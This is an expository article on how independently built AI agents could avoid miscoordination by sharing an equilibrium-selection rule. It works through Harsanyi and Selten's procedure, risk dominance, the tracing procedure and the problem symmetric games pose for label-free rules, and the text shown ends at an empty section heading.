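# Shared equilibrium-selection rules as a way for independently built AI agents to coordinate

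## Games with several equilibria and the case for a shared rule

In game theory, equilibrium selection is the problem of determining which of several stable outcomes, or equilibria, the players of a game will reach, or ought to reach. Many games have several equilibria, and players who aim for different ones can all end up worse off than if they had settled on any one of them. This is now also an engineering problem, because companies are releasing AI agents (programs that act for a user, or steer a machine, without step-by-step instruction) that meet other companies' agents with no chance to make arrangements first. In 1988 the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a procedure meant to pick exactly one equilibrium in any game. If every developer built the same procedure into its agents, the agents might reach the same outcome without communicating.

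### Two robots in a corridor

Two delivery robots made by different firms might meet head-on in a narrow corridor. Each has to swerve to its own left or its own right. They pass if both go left or both go right. If one goes left and the other right, they head for the same wall and collide.

Game theorists describe such a situation as a game: a list of players, a list of actions for each player, and a number for each player at every combination of actions. The number is the player's payoff, and it measures how good the outcome is for that player. With 1 for passing and 0 for colliding, the corridor looks like this (the first robot's payoff comes first in each cell):

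| | Second robot: left | Second robot: right |
|---|---|---|
| First robot: left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First robot: right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) uses the same table as its example of a pure coordination game, in which the players want the same thing and do not care how they get it.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. "Both left" is an equilibrium because a robot that switched to the right would crash, and "both right" is one for the same reason. The third equilibrium uses mixed strategies, which choose among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Each robot flips a coin to pick a side. Its expected payoff is ½ on either side when its partner does the same, so it gains nothing by changing strategy, but the robots collide half the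 time.

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. The problem is that a game can have several. Van Damme's survey *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002) cites a result that almost every game with *k* equilibria in pure strategies has at least 2*k* − 1 in total. The corridor game has two in pure strategies and three in total.

The robots at least have no quarrel. In the game that economists call the battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple choosing an evening out, the players want to match but disagree about where. Let two agents choose between meeting places A and B:

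| | Second agent: A | Second agent: B |
|---|---|---|
| First agent: A | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First agent: B | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

The game has three equilibria. In one, both agents are at A, which the first agent prefers, and in another, both are at B, which the second prefers. The third is mixed and gives each agent a lower expected payoff than either of the others.

### How rational agents miscoordinate

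Miscoordination occurs when each player follows some equilibrium, but the players follow different equilibria or their actions do not match. The second case includes the coin-flippers, who follow the same equilibrium but can still crash.

Two robots can collide even when both choose rationally. Suppose the first robot expects its partner to go left, because every robot it met in testing went left, and the second expects its partner to go right for the same kind of reason. Each makes the best choice given what it expects, and they collide. Believing that the other is rational doesn't help either robot predict what the other will do, because going left is rational for a robot that expects others to go left, and the same is true of going right.

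A strategy is strictly dominated if another one does better against everything the partner might do. In general, players who are rational, believe each other rational, believe that the others believe it, and so on, will avoid every strategy removed by repeated elimination of dominated ones, but the assumption rules out nothing more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which each player has three actions. One of Bob's actions always gives him less than another, so Ann can discount it. One of Ann's actions is then dominated too, so Bob can discount that. In the remaining two-by-two game, each player gets 3 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Neither has a dominated action left, so all four outcomes are still possible.

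In the battle of the sexes, a little optimism on both sides is enough to prevent coordination. Let *q* be the probability the first agent assigns to its partner going to A. The first agent then earns 3*q* on average by going to A and 1 − *q* by going to B, so A is better when *q* is above ¼. The same calculation applies to the second agent with A and B swapped. If each thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other will give way, both choose their favourite and get nothing.

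The players lack a way to pin down each other's expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a couple who have lost each other in a department store. He should go to the second floor only if he expects her to go there. She will go only if she expects him to, so she must expect him to expect her there, and so on without end. Common knowledge would resolve this regress. A fact is common knowledge among some people when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit. Everyone can know a fact without its being common knowledge. For example, each student in a class may know privately that the teacher will be late but suppose that nobody else does. When one of them says it aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge, and publishing a standard works in much the same way.

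*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) shows that players need less knowledge than the endless chain of knowing what others know suggests. If each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, and nobody has to know that the others know. Often players can only assign probabilities to each other's actions. In a two-player game, those probabilities form an equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, each other's rationality and each other's probabilities. With three or more players, the probabilities must also be common knowledge, and any differences between the players' assessments must come only from differences in their information.

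Even the two-player result does not guarantee coordination. Two robots that each give even odds to left and right, and know this about each other, meet all its requirements and may still crash. The theorems also do not explain how players would come to know what others will choose, a gap that a shared rule is supposed to fill.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems fail, includes a small demonstration using two copies of the language model GPT-3.5. The researchers trained one further on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A separate model described road scenes to both. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5 percent), compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training. Each copy followed a custom that would have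 worked if both had followed it. The researchers used a model several generations old and created the conflict on purpose, so the figure doesn't estimate how often real cars would get stuck.

The survey defines miscoordination more narrowly, as occurring between agents with identical preferences, and classifies failures between agents with partly opposed interests as "conflict". Agents working for rival firms will seldom have identical preferences, so a definition that also covers the battle of the sexes is more useful for judging a rule meant for rival firms to share.

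### What "independently built" rules out

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of cars from Waymo, Tesla and Wayve, which have to coordinate on the road although each firm developed its own. Researchers call this task zero-shot coordination, which means coordinating with a separately trained partner at the first meeting. The developers may not share policies (an agent's full plan of what to do in each situation), and the agents may not talk beforehand or retrain once they have met. But the developers may agree in advance on a general method, provided that it is not tailored to any particular game.

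"Independently built" excludes joint training, shared agent code and a partner known in advance, but it allows a published standard. Such a standard would fix the answer that a program must return for a given game, and each firm would write its own program to return it. For corridors, developers could simply agree to keep left, much as traffic law does for roads. A general rule is meant to cover situations that nobody thought to list.

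Two scores show whether agents have the problem. Self-play means testing an agent with the partner it was trained with, and cross-play means testing it with a partner trained separately. Since the two seats in a game may differ, Hayler and colleagues average over both seatings. If J(x, y) is the expected score with x in the first seat and y in the second, the cross-play score of agents *i* and *j* is

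½ [ J(*i*, *j*) + J(*j*, *i*) ].

If a training method settles on "left" in half its runs and "right" in the other half, every robot it produces scores 1 in self-play, but two robots from separate runs score ½ on average in cross-play. A good self-play score with a poor cross-play score indicates miscoordination, whereas a poor self-play score suggests that the agents cannot play the game at all.

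Agents can score far worse with unfamiliar partners than with the partners they trained with. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) measured this gap in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Twelve agents trained with what was then the leading method averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their own training partners, but 2.52 when paired with one another. The agents had invented private codes during training. One would hint at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner would take the hint as an instruction to play the second.

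Language models can play a game without training on it first, but having read much the same text does not reliably lead them to compatible strategies. Hayler and colleagues had five leading models write complete strategies, as code, for nine small cooperative games. The instructions explained cross-play and asked for strategies that would do well in it, but the strategies still scored clearly better with the partner strategies written alongside them than with independently written ones. If every agent followed a rule that assigns one set of strategies to each game, this gap would vanish, because an unfamiliar partner would play exactly what a training partner would have played.

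### From a theory of rationality to a standard

Harsanyi and Selten wanted game theory to predict "what strategies rational players will follow", a phrase van Damme quotes from their book. Nash had justified his equilibrium in 1950 partly by the principle that "a rational prediction should be unique", but that principle is hard to satisfy in a game with three equilibria. Harsanyi and Selten tried to preserve it with a theory that would recommend a single set of strategies for every game. The recommendation had to be self-enforcing, meaning that no player could gain by departing from it alone, and it had to depend only on the game's mathematical structure, whatever the setting.

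That last demand is contentious. Suppose that the first agent in the battle of the sexes could have taken a sure payoff of 2 and walked away, but chose to play. It could have earned at most 1 by going to B, so its choice to play suggests that it will go to A. If the second agent had been the one to turn down the sure 2, that choice would suggest B instead. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, who led a rival line of work, had in mind a theory that keeps both equilibria and uses the context to choose between them. Harsanyi and Selten ignore the walk-away option once play has begun, so they always select the same equilibrium for the same payoff table. Van Damme calls the two approaches incompatible and each of them coherent. The Harsanyi–Selten approach has a practical attraction for machines that have never met, since they need not agree on what each other's earlier moves meant.

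The engineering half of the idea has a separate origin in *Rules of Encounter*, which Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin published in 1994. Hebrew University lists the book as the most frequently cited reference from its early research on multi-agent systems. Rosenschein and Zlotkin assumed that designers from competing companies could meet in advance, much as a standards committee does, and agree on the rules of interaction for a domain such as scheduling appointments. Each company would then build an agent that served its own customer within those rules, so no agent had to be benevolent. The designers would agree on the game itself (who bids, who pays, what counts as a deal), one domain at a time, whereas a selection rule leaves the game unchanged and picks one of its equilibria.

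Hu and colleagues imagined independent designers whose agents will meet in situations that nobody can foresee, and asked "what learning rule should these designers agree on?" A learning rule in their sense is a function that takes a game and returns strategies for playing it. A selection rule does the same without a training run. Their answer, a training method called other-play, differs from Harsanyi and Selten's.

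Harsanyi and Selten needed a rule so convincing that any rational player would arrive at it unaided. If developers instead adopt a rule as a standard, it can contain quite arbitrary choices, as long as they all adopt the same ones. Such a rule needs much less theoretical justification, but it depends more on developers agreeing to use it.

### The argument in five conditions

Stated in full, the case for a shared selection rule runs as follows. If

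1. the rule returns exactly one equilibrium for every game (one answer),
2. that equilibrium is worth coordinating on (a useful answer),
3. all the agents give the rule the same game (the same input),
4. each agent can compute the answer (computability), and
5. each agent follows the answer and expects the others to follow it (compliance),

then the agents do not miscoordinate. The logic is short. The same game put into the same function yields the same equilibrium for every agent, each plays its part of it, and the parts fit. Agents can of course pass each other by luck with none of this in place. But take away any one condition and the corridor supplies a way to crash, or to do needlessly badly.

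The rule must select a single equilibrium, because if it allowed either "both left" or "both right", the robots could still choose different sides. It also has to cover every game, because the developers do not know which ones will come up.

The conclusion depends on the requirement that the rule give a useful answer. Without it, a rule could satisfy every other condition by always returning the coin-flipping equilibrium, and the robots would still collide half the time. A rule could also choose an equilibrium that is safe but wasteful. If passing on the left saved both robots a long detour and the rule chose the right, they would avoid colliding but both take the detour.

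Agents that share a selection rule can still choose different equilibria if their inputs differ. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor, and both follow the rule of choosing the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Their sensors place a puddle on opposite sides of the corridor, so the first robot rates passing on the left slightly higher and the second rates passing on the right slightly higher. They collide even though both apply the rule correctly.

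The robots need a rule they can compute quickly, because they have perhaps three seconds. If one finishes the calculation and the other runs out of time and falls back on a default, they are following different rules.

If every agent follows the rule, their actions fit together, whatever each expects of the others. But a self-interested agent has reason to follow it only if it is confident enough that the others will too. A robot told to go left should obey only if it thinks its partner is more likely than not to go left. Where interests diverge, the agent that the rule disfavours can need more confidence than that. Suppose the rule selects A in the battle of the sexes, where A gives the first agent 3 and the second agent 1. If *q* is now the second agent's probability that the first goes to A, the second expects *q* from going to A and 3(1 − *q*) from going to B, so it should comply only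 if *q* exceeds ¾. The first agent needs only a probability above ¼ that the second goes to A.

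## How the Harsanyi–Selten rule picks one equilibrium

A developer can read Harsanyi and Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) as the specification of a program that takes a game and outputs one strategy per player. Mitzkewitz's *Equilibrium Selection and Simple Signaling Games* (2017) gives a short user's guide to the theory. In the 1988 book's foreword, which Mitzkewitz quotes, Robert Aumann compares the theory to the first heavier-than-air flying machine, whose main implication was "that it can be done".

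### What the rule may take into account

Van Damme presents the demands described in the previous section as the theory's three postulates. The theory's recommendation must be unique, it must be self-enforcing, and it must be available for every game, whatever the setting. Harsanyi and Selten called the third postulate endogenous expectations, because the players' expectations of each other must come from the game itself.

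In programming terms, the rule is therefore a function whose only argument is a description of the game, which lists the players, their possible moves, what they know when they move, and the payoffs. The description does not include the manufacturers' names, the record of earlier meetings or the local custom. The postulates also force symmetric solutions on symmetric games, which is a problem for the two robots in the corridor.

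A more convenient consequence is subgame consistency. If a later stage forms a game in its own right, the rule gives it the same solution as it would alone. This is the principle behind ignoring the walk-away option in the previous section. It also means that an agent that has lost its log of earlier moves can recompute its part from the present position.

### The steps of the procedure

The procedure shrinks and splits a game until the remaining pieces are small enough to solve, then puts the solutions back together.

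1. Standard form. The input is the full description of who moves when and with what information. The output lists separately every point at which a player may have to choose, and records which points belong to the same player.
2. Uniform perturbation. Every action receives the same small minimum probability ε, as if players sometimes pressed the wrong button. Steps 3 to 8 work on this slightly noisy copy of the game.
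3. Cells. A cell is a group of players whose best choices depend only on one another, such as two robots in one corridor while two more meet in another. The procedure solves each of the smallest cells as a separate game and inserts the results into whatever remains.
4. Reduction. An action is inferior if some other action is a best reply whenever it is, and in further cases too. The procedure deletes inferior actions and merges those between which a player is always indifferent into one equal-odds mixture. If the smaller game splits into new cells, the program returns to step 3.
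5. Primitive formations. A formation is a set of actions for each player that contains every best reply to play within the set. The procedure finds the primitive ones, which have no smaller formation inside them.
6. First candidates. Each primitive formation contributes one equilibrium. A strict equilibrium, in which every player would lose by changing its action alone, is a primitive formation by itself and goes straight onto the list. For larger formations the tracing procedure, explained below, finds the candidate.
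7. Comparison. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets more in it. Where neither does, the procedure compares them by risk dominance. It keeps the least dominated candidates and repeats the comparison until the list stops shrinking.
8. Substitution. If several candidates remain, the tracing procedure starts from the average of their strategies and finds one equilibrium to replace them all. The program then compares this substitute with any candidates that the last round of step 7 removed. Every substitution trades at least two candidates for one, so the loop must end.
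9. The limit. The program lets ε shrink to zero and returns the equilibrium that the solutions approach.

This is still a simplification. Mitzkewitz's guide omits some parts, such as a measure of "strategic distance" between equilibria. The full procedure also sometimes returns to an earlier step, and the book uses a flow chart to show when.

The deliberate errors in step 2 remove equilibria that rest on empty threats. A shop might deter a rival by threatening a price war that would ruin them both. If the rival stays out, the shop never has to carry out the threat, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. If the rival sometimes enters by mistake, the shop has to plan a response it would actually want to make. But the errors can also distort the result. Van Damme constructed a game in which the procedure selects an action that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse,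 because the errors made it look worthwhile.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Step 7 contains the most disputed choice in the theory. Suppose two warehouse robots can lift a heavy crate together or carry parcels separately. If only one goes to the crate, it achieves nothing, and the other can carry all the parcels.

| | Second robot: crate | Second robot: parcels |
|---|---|---|
| First robot: crate | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
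| First robot: parcels | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who need each other to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. The payoffs come from van Damme's example. "Both crate" and "both parcels" are strict equilibria, and "both crate" payoff-dominates "both parcels" by 4 to 2.

"Both crate" is also the riskier outcome. If *q* is the probability that the partner goes to the crate, a robot's expected payoff is 4*q* from going there too and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*, from carrying parcels. Going to the crate is better only if *q* is above ⅔.

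Risk dominance compares such risks across both players. A player's deviation loss at an equilibrium is the amount it loses by changing its action alone. A robot that deviates from "both crate" gets 3 instead of 4, a loss of 1, while a robot that deviates from "both parcels" gets 0 instead of 2, a loss of 2. In a two-player game with two actions each and two strict equilibria, the equilibrium with the larger product of deviation losses risk-dominates the other. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 for "both crate" and 2 × 2 = 4 for "both parcels", so "both parcels" risk-dominates "both crate".

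Harsanyi and Selten derived the test of multiplying the losses from a few requirements. They required that in any such game, either one equilibrium dominates or there is a tie, and that a symmetric game in which the players prefer opposite equilibria is a tie. They also required that the result depend only on the players' best replies, and that making an equilibrium more attractive to one player can only help that equilibrium. Van Damme sketches the proof. Two games have the same best replies exactly when their critical probabilities (⅔ for each robot in the crate game) are the same, so the result can depend only on those two numbers. In a symmetric game with opposite preferences, which is a tie, they add up to 1. Raising a payoff at one equilibrium lowers one of the critical probabilities for playing it, so that equilibrium must win when they add up to less than 1. In the crate game they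 add up to 1⅓, so the crate equilibrium loses.

Payoff dominance and risk dominance therefore select different equilibria in this game, and the 1988 theory selects the crate because it ranks payoff dominance first. Van Damme finds the arguments for this ranking less than convincing. Harsanyi and Selten conceded in a postscript that players cannot be expected to reach the better equilibrium unless payoff dominance is part of their idea of rationality "from the very beginning". A published standard can stipulate that payoff dominance takes priority.

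When players disagree about which equilibrium is better, the rule uses risk dominance to choose between them. In the battle of the sexes from the previous section, the products are 3 × 1 at A and 1 × 3 at B. They tie, so the procedure goes on to step 8 and ends at the mixed equilibrium. If the second agent's payoff at B were 4 instead of 3, B would have the larger product, 4 to 3, and the rule would pick B. Comparing the products does not require comparing one agent's satisfaction with another's, because doubling all of one agent's payoffs doubles both products, so their order stays the same.

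The rule also gives definite answers to bargaining problems. If two players must agree on how to divide a dollar, and one of them could walk away with α dollars, the rule gives that player √α or ½ of a dollar, whichever is larger. An outside offer of 20 cents leaves the split even, while one of 36 cents raises the player's share to 60 cents.

Even in the 1988 theory, payoff dominance does not always select the outcome that is better for everyone, because it applies only after the game has been split into cells. In one of van Damme's examples, one of three players moves first and can end the game, giving everyone a payoff of 1. If the first mover continues, the other two must match their actions. Matching on the first action gives all three players 2, and matching on the second gives those two 3 and the first mover nothing. Continuing and then matching on the first action is an equilibrium.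 But the procedure solves the two-player stage first and selects the second action, which is better for both of those players. The first mover foresees getting nothing and ends the game, so all three get 1.

### The tracing procedure

The product test covers only games with two players and two actions each. For larger games, risk dominance depends on the tracing procedure, which Harsanyi introduced in 1975. The procedure starts from a prior, which is a shared initial belief about how likely each player is to take each action. It then adjusts beliefs and plans together until they form an equilibrium.

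Herings and van den Elzen (1998), in *Computation of the Nash Equilibrium Selected by the Tracing Procedure*, define the linear version by mixing two games. Let Rᵢ(s) be player *i*'s payoff when everyone follows the strategies *s*, and Rᵢ(sᵢ, p) its payoff when it plays sᵢ while the others behave as the prior *p* predicts. For every *t* between 0 and 1, player *i*'s payoff in the mixed game is

(1 − t) · Rᵢ(sᵢ, p) + t · Rᵢ(s).

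At *t* = 0, each player responds only to the prior, so nobody's payoff depends on what the others really do and the game is easy to solve. At *t* = 1, they play the real game. The procedure solves the easy game and follows the solution as *t* rises to 1. Herings and Peeters (2006) show in *Homotopy Methods to Compute Equilibria in Game Theory* that many other methods for computing equilibria also gradually transform an easy problem into a hard one.

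Suppose that, in the crate game, the prior gives the first robot a probability of 0.5 of going to the crate and the second robot a probability of 0.8. The expected payoffs then develop as follows:

| *t* | First robot: crate / parcels | Second robot: crate / parcels | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.20 / 2.80 | 2.00 / 2.50 | The first robot plans on the crate, the second on parcels |
| ⅙ | 2.67 / 2.67 | 2.33 / 2.58 | The first robot switches to parcels |
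| 1 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 | Both carry parcels |

The first robot initially expects its partner to join it at the crate. As *t* rises, it gives more weight to its partner's actual plan, which is to carry parcels. Its two options are equally good at *t* = ⅙, and above that value it switches to parcels. The second robot would have switched to the crate at *t* = ⅓ if the first had still been going there. With priors of 0.6 and 0.9, the second robot would have switched first and both would have ended up at the crate.

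The result thus depends on the prior. *Log Tracing*, a manual page for the path-following software sgamesolver, describes trying many priors as a way to find several equilibria of one game. A selection rule can't leave the prior open, so the theory prescribes one for each use of the procedure. For a primitive formation in step 6, the prior gives equal probability to each of a player's actions. For a substitution in step 8, the prior is the average of the tied candidates' strategies.

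To compare two equilibria in step 7, the theory assumes that each player believes the others already know which one is the solution. The player assigns some probability *z* to the first equilibrium and chooses its best reply. Nobody else knows *z*, so they treat all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. In the crate game, each robot goes to the crate if its *z* is above ⅔, so the prior probability that it goes there is ⅓. Both robots choose parcels at *t* = 0 and neither ever switches, so the tracing procedure agrees with the product test.

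### Whether there is always one answer

The linear tracing procedure sometimes fails to give a single answer. If the first robot's prior stays at 0.5 and the second's is raised to 1, the first robot's best response switches from the crate to parcels at *t* = ⅓, the same point at which the second's switches from parcels to the crate. Both end up with parcels if the first robot switches, or at the crate if the second does. A third path leads to the mixed equilibrium, and the procedure cannot choose among the three.

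Harsanyi proved that, for a given prior, almost all games have only one path. Payoffs drawn at random would almost never produce an exception, but people who model situations as games tend to use round numbers and equal roles, which make exceptions more likely. Herings and van den Elzen remark that degenerate cases in game theory are "often the rule rather than the exception".

The logarithmic tracing procedure settles these cases. It adds the following term to player *i*'s payoff in the mixed game:

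η · (1 − t) · αᵢ · Σ ln sᵢ(a).

The sum runs over the player's actions, sᵢ(a) is the probability that the player chooses action *a*, and αᵢ is the most that the player's own choice can change its payoff. Because the logarithm of a number near zero is large and negative, the term penalises any strategy that almost rules out an action. With this term, there is a single path from a single starting point for all but finitely many small positive η. The procedure follows the path to *t* = 1 and then lets η shrink to zero. Whenever the linear version gives one answer, this procedure gives the same one.

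Harsanyi's original argument for this construction had gaps. According to van Damme, three mathematicians pointed out in 1991 that the solutions need not form a curve and that the final limit need not exist. They repaired the argument by excluding the exceptional values of η, so the logarithmic procedure does return exactly one equilibrium for every game and prior.

That equilibrium may be a poor one. In the tied example, the logarithmic procedure ends at the mixed equilibrium, where each robot goes to the crate with probability ⅔, so the robots choose different tasks in four meetings out of nine. The priors in this example were chosen to produce a tie, and the theory's prior for the crate game doesn't produce one. But ties are unavoidable under the theory in the corridor and the battle of the sexes.

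One gap remains in step 9. The solution of the noisy game could in principle keep changing as ε shrinks, leaving no limit to return. The 1988 book does not examine this possibility, but refers to an unpublished 1977 working paper by Harsanyi and Selten which, in van Damme's summary, suggests that "there should be no difficulties". A standard could avoid the problem by fixing ε at, say, one in a million. The answer would then be an exact equilibrium of the noisy game and very nearly an equilibrium of the real game. With ε fixed and the logarithmic procedure, the theory meets the condition of giving one answer.

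The rule's answer can still depend on when agents apply it. Suppose three agents compute the solution of a game and one commits to its part. If the other two run the rule again on the smaller game that remains, they may get a different answer. Van Damme reports a 1996 theorem by Henk Norde and colleagues that no rule for selecting among Nash equilibria can avoid this problem in every game if it always gives an answer and lets a lone player maximise its payoff. Subgame consistency helps only when play has reached a self-contained later stage. For simultaneous moves, a standard should require agents to compute the solution once, for the whole game.

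### Which version of the rule

Harsanyi later replaced the theory in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995). He measured how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, used these measures to estimate the probability that each equilibrium would emerge, and took the most probable one as the solution. The new theory avoids cycles by comparing all equilibria at once. Under the older pairwise comparisons, in games larger than two by two, one equilibrium can risk-dominate a second, which risk-dominates a third, which risk-dominates the first. But the new definition gives a solution only "when this equilibrium is unique", so ties need separate treatment.

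Harsanyi's 1995 version also drops payoff comparisons, so it picks a different equilibrium in the crate game. A robot running the 1988 version goes to the crate, while one running the 1995 version carries parcels. When they meet, the first gets 0 and the second gets 3, even though both developers implemented a version of Harsanyi's theory.

The 1988 answer is worth twice as much to each robot if both follow it, but a robot should go to the crate only if it is more than ⅔ sure that its partner will too. Under the 1995 answer, a robot needs much less confidence in its partner, since carrying parcels is the better choice whenever the partner is more than ⅓ likely to do the same. Developers who expected only some agents to adopt the rule would have a reason to prefer the later version.

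Even a standard that selected the less risky equilibrium would have to define risk. Suppose *n* robots each get 1 if they all help to lift a load, a robot that helps gets 0 if any other stays out, and a robot that stays out always gets 0.3. The 1988 prior gives each robot a probability of 0.7 of helping, so lifting risk-dominates staying out if the probability that the other *n* − 1 robots all help, 0.7^(*n* − 1), is more than 0.3. This is true for up to four robots. In 1993 Hans Carlsson and van Damme derived a different test by assuming that players observe the payoffs with slight errors. Under their test, a robot should help only if 1/*n* is more than 0.3, so the two tests agree for teams of two or three robots, but only the 1988 test favors lifting in a team of four.

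Existing software could add to the confusion. *The Logarithmic Stochastic Tracing Procedure* extends the logarithmic method to games that move through a series of states, with guaranteed convergence and public code. Herings and Peeters list three algorithms that compute the equilibrium selected by Harsanyi and Selten's theory. But the tracing procedure is only one part of the 1988 rule, and it needs a prior to start from. The complete rule selects "both crate" in the crate game, but a developer who ran only the tracing procedure with equal odds for each action would get "both parcels", because ½ is below the critical ⅔.

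## Symmetric games and the need for shared labels

The second condition for a shared rule is that it select an equilibrium worth coordinating on. The Harsanyi–Selten rule can fail this condition in symmetric games because it ignores the names of players and actions, and sometimes only those names distinguish one good equilibrium from another. In the battle of the sexes, the rule selects an equilibrium in which the two agents go to different places more than half the time.

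### Why a symmetric game gets a symmetric solution

Two games are isomorphic if they are the same except for the names of players and actions. More exactly, an isomorphism pairs each player in one game with a player in the other, and each player's actions with their counterpart's, so that matching choices always give matching players the same payoffs. A label-free rule does not depend on these names, so it gives isomorphic games matching solutions. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that Harsanyi and Selten's solution has this property. Such a rule suits machines from different firms, because one firm's software may store "left" as action 0 and another's as action 1.

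A symmetry is an isomorphism from a game to itself. In the corridor, swapping left and right for both robots is a symmetry. In the battle of the sexes, swapping the places and the agents together is a symmetry, but swapping the places alone is not, because the first agent prefers A.

Let *f* be a label-free rule that gives one answer, *G* a game and φ a relabelling. Being label-free means that *f*(φ(*G*)) = φ(*f*(*G*)): solving the relabelled game gives the relabelled solution. If φ is a symmetry of *G*, then φ(*G*) = *G*, and therefore

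*f*(*G*) = *f*(φ(*G*)) = φ(*f*(*G*)).

So the symmetry leaves the solution unchanged. The proof depends on the rule returning only one answer. A rule that returned "both left" and "both right" together would satisfy the symmetry, because swapping left and right just exchanges the two, but a rule that returned only one of them would not.

In the corridor, swapping the labels "left" and "right" turns "left with probability *p*" into "left with probability 1 − *p*". These are the same strategy only if *p* is ½. Any rule that ignores the labels and selects a single strategy therefore makes each robot independently choose left or right with equal probability, so they collide half the time.

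### What the symmetric solution is worth

In the battle of the sexes, the symmetry exchanges "both at A" and "both at B", so a label-free rule has to select the mixed equilibrium. The first agent is willing to randomise only if both places pay it equally, which happens at the threshold found earlier: the second agent goes to A with probability ¼ and to B, its own favourite, with probability ¾. By symmetry, the first agent goes to A with probability ¾. (Van Damme's survey prints these weights the wrong way round. If the second agent went to A three times in four, the first would do best to go there every time.)

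The agents meet at A with probability ¾ × ¼ = 3/16, and at B with the same probability, so they match in 3/8 of their meetings and miscoordinate in the other 5/8, even though both follow a correctly selected equilibrium. Each earns 3 × 3/16 + 1 × 3/16 = 0.75 on average, which is less than the 1 that the worse-off agent earns in a pure equilibrium. Without any rule, an agent could guarantee itself the same average, wherever its partner went, by going to its favourite place a quarter of the time.

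The same thing happens when two identical vehicles reach opposite ends of a tunnel that is wide enough for one. Each can wait or go. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, give suitable payoffs for a game of this kind, which economists call chicken:

| | Second vehicle: wait | Second vehicle: go |
|---|---|---|
| First vehicle: wait | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
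| First vehicle: go | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In each pure equilibrium, one vehicle goes and the other waits. The game stays the same if the vehicles are swapped, so a rule that doesn't use labels must give both the same strategy. In the only equilibrium where they share a strategy, each waits with probability 0.9. The expected payoff is then −1 × 0.1 = −0.1 for waiting and 0.9 − 10 × 0.1 = −0.1 for going. (The paper omits the minus sign.) Both vehicles wait in 81 percent of meetings, one passes while the other waits in 18 percent, and they crash in 1 percent. A fleet with a thousand such meetings a day would have about ten daily crashes.

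That is still far better than having no rule. Tewolde and colleagues observe that if each vehicle picks the asymmetric equilibrium that is best for itself, both go, which is the worst outcome in the table.

Collisions are more likely in larger groups. Suppose *N* identical agents each need a different one of *N* charging bays and choose at random. A given agent shares its bay with probability 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^(*N* − 1), which is ½ for two agents. *Position* (2026), a paper on teams of learning agents, gives the limit for large *N* as 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent.

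A symmetric solution can also be adequate. In another example from Tewolde and colleagues, two players get 12 each if they both choose yellow, both blue or both green, 10 each if they both choose red, and nothing if their colours differ. Yellow, blue and green are interchangeable, so a label-free rule can't pick one of them, and randomising over them earns only 4 on average. The rule can select red because no other colour is interchangeable with it. The 1988 procedure also selects red, but less directly. It first eliminates red by payoff dominance, which leaves the three better colours tied. It then replaces them with the random mixture, compares this with red, and selects red because it earns 10 rather than 4. Each player gets 2 less than they could if they were able to tell the better colours apart.

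### Rules that use labels

When equilibria differ only by a symmetry of the game, a rule needs labels to choose between them, and every agent must attach the same labels to the same things. Agents whose labels don't match can do worse than agents that choose at random. Suppose the standard requires robots to choose the action with the lowest number, but one firm numbers left first and the other numbers right first. A robot from one firm will then collide with a robot from the other every time they meet, whereas robots that chose at random would collide half the time.

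In *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996), the computer scientist Craig Boutilier proposed a way for agents that all share one payoff to coordinate using labels. Under his lexicographic convention, everyone knows a fixed order of the agents and a fixed order of each agent's actions. The agents sort the best combinations of actions as a dictionary sorts words, by the first agent's action, then by the second agent's, and so on, and play the combination at the top. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion possible combinations, but they need to share only eleven short lists, one ordering the agents and ten ordering their actions.

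Which order the agents need depends on the game's symmetry. Ranking the robots doesn't help in the corridor, because swapping left and right doesn't change their ranking, so they need an order of actions. In the tunnel and the battle of the sexes, every symmetry that exchanges the equilibria also swaps the players, so an order of agents is enough. The rule can pick the equilibrium that the higher-ranked agent prefers.

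Treutlein and colleagues proved that a tie-breaking function, a fixed, shared ranking of otherwise equally good solutions, solves the label-free coordination problem as they define it. They did not regard this as a success, because they think zero-shot coordination research is meant to find methods that work without arbitrary prior agreements. They therefore proposed a stricter version of the problem, in which developers may share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds. Firms that adopt a published standard don't face this restriction, so they can include the ranking in the standard.

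A committee can rank left and right, but it cannot rank actions that an agent will think up next year. It could use a general ordering such as the alphabet, but this works only if the agents use the same words, and language models do not always agree even about alphabetical order. The way a developer writes the game down can also introduce labels. *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation* shows that turning a symmetric payoff table into a sequence of moves may destroy the symmetry, because one player has to move first. Two developers who put different players first would then break the tie in opposite directions.

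### Identifiers and the example of aircraft

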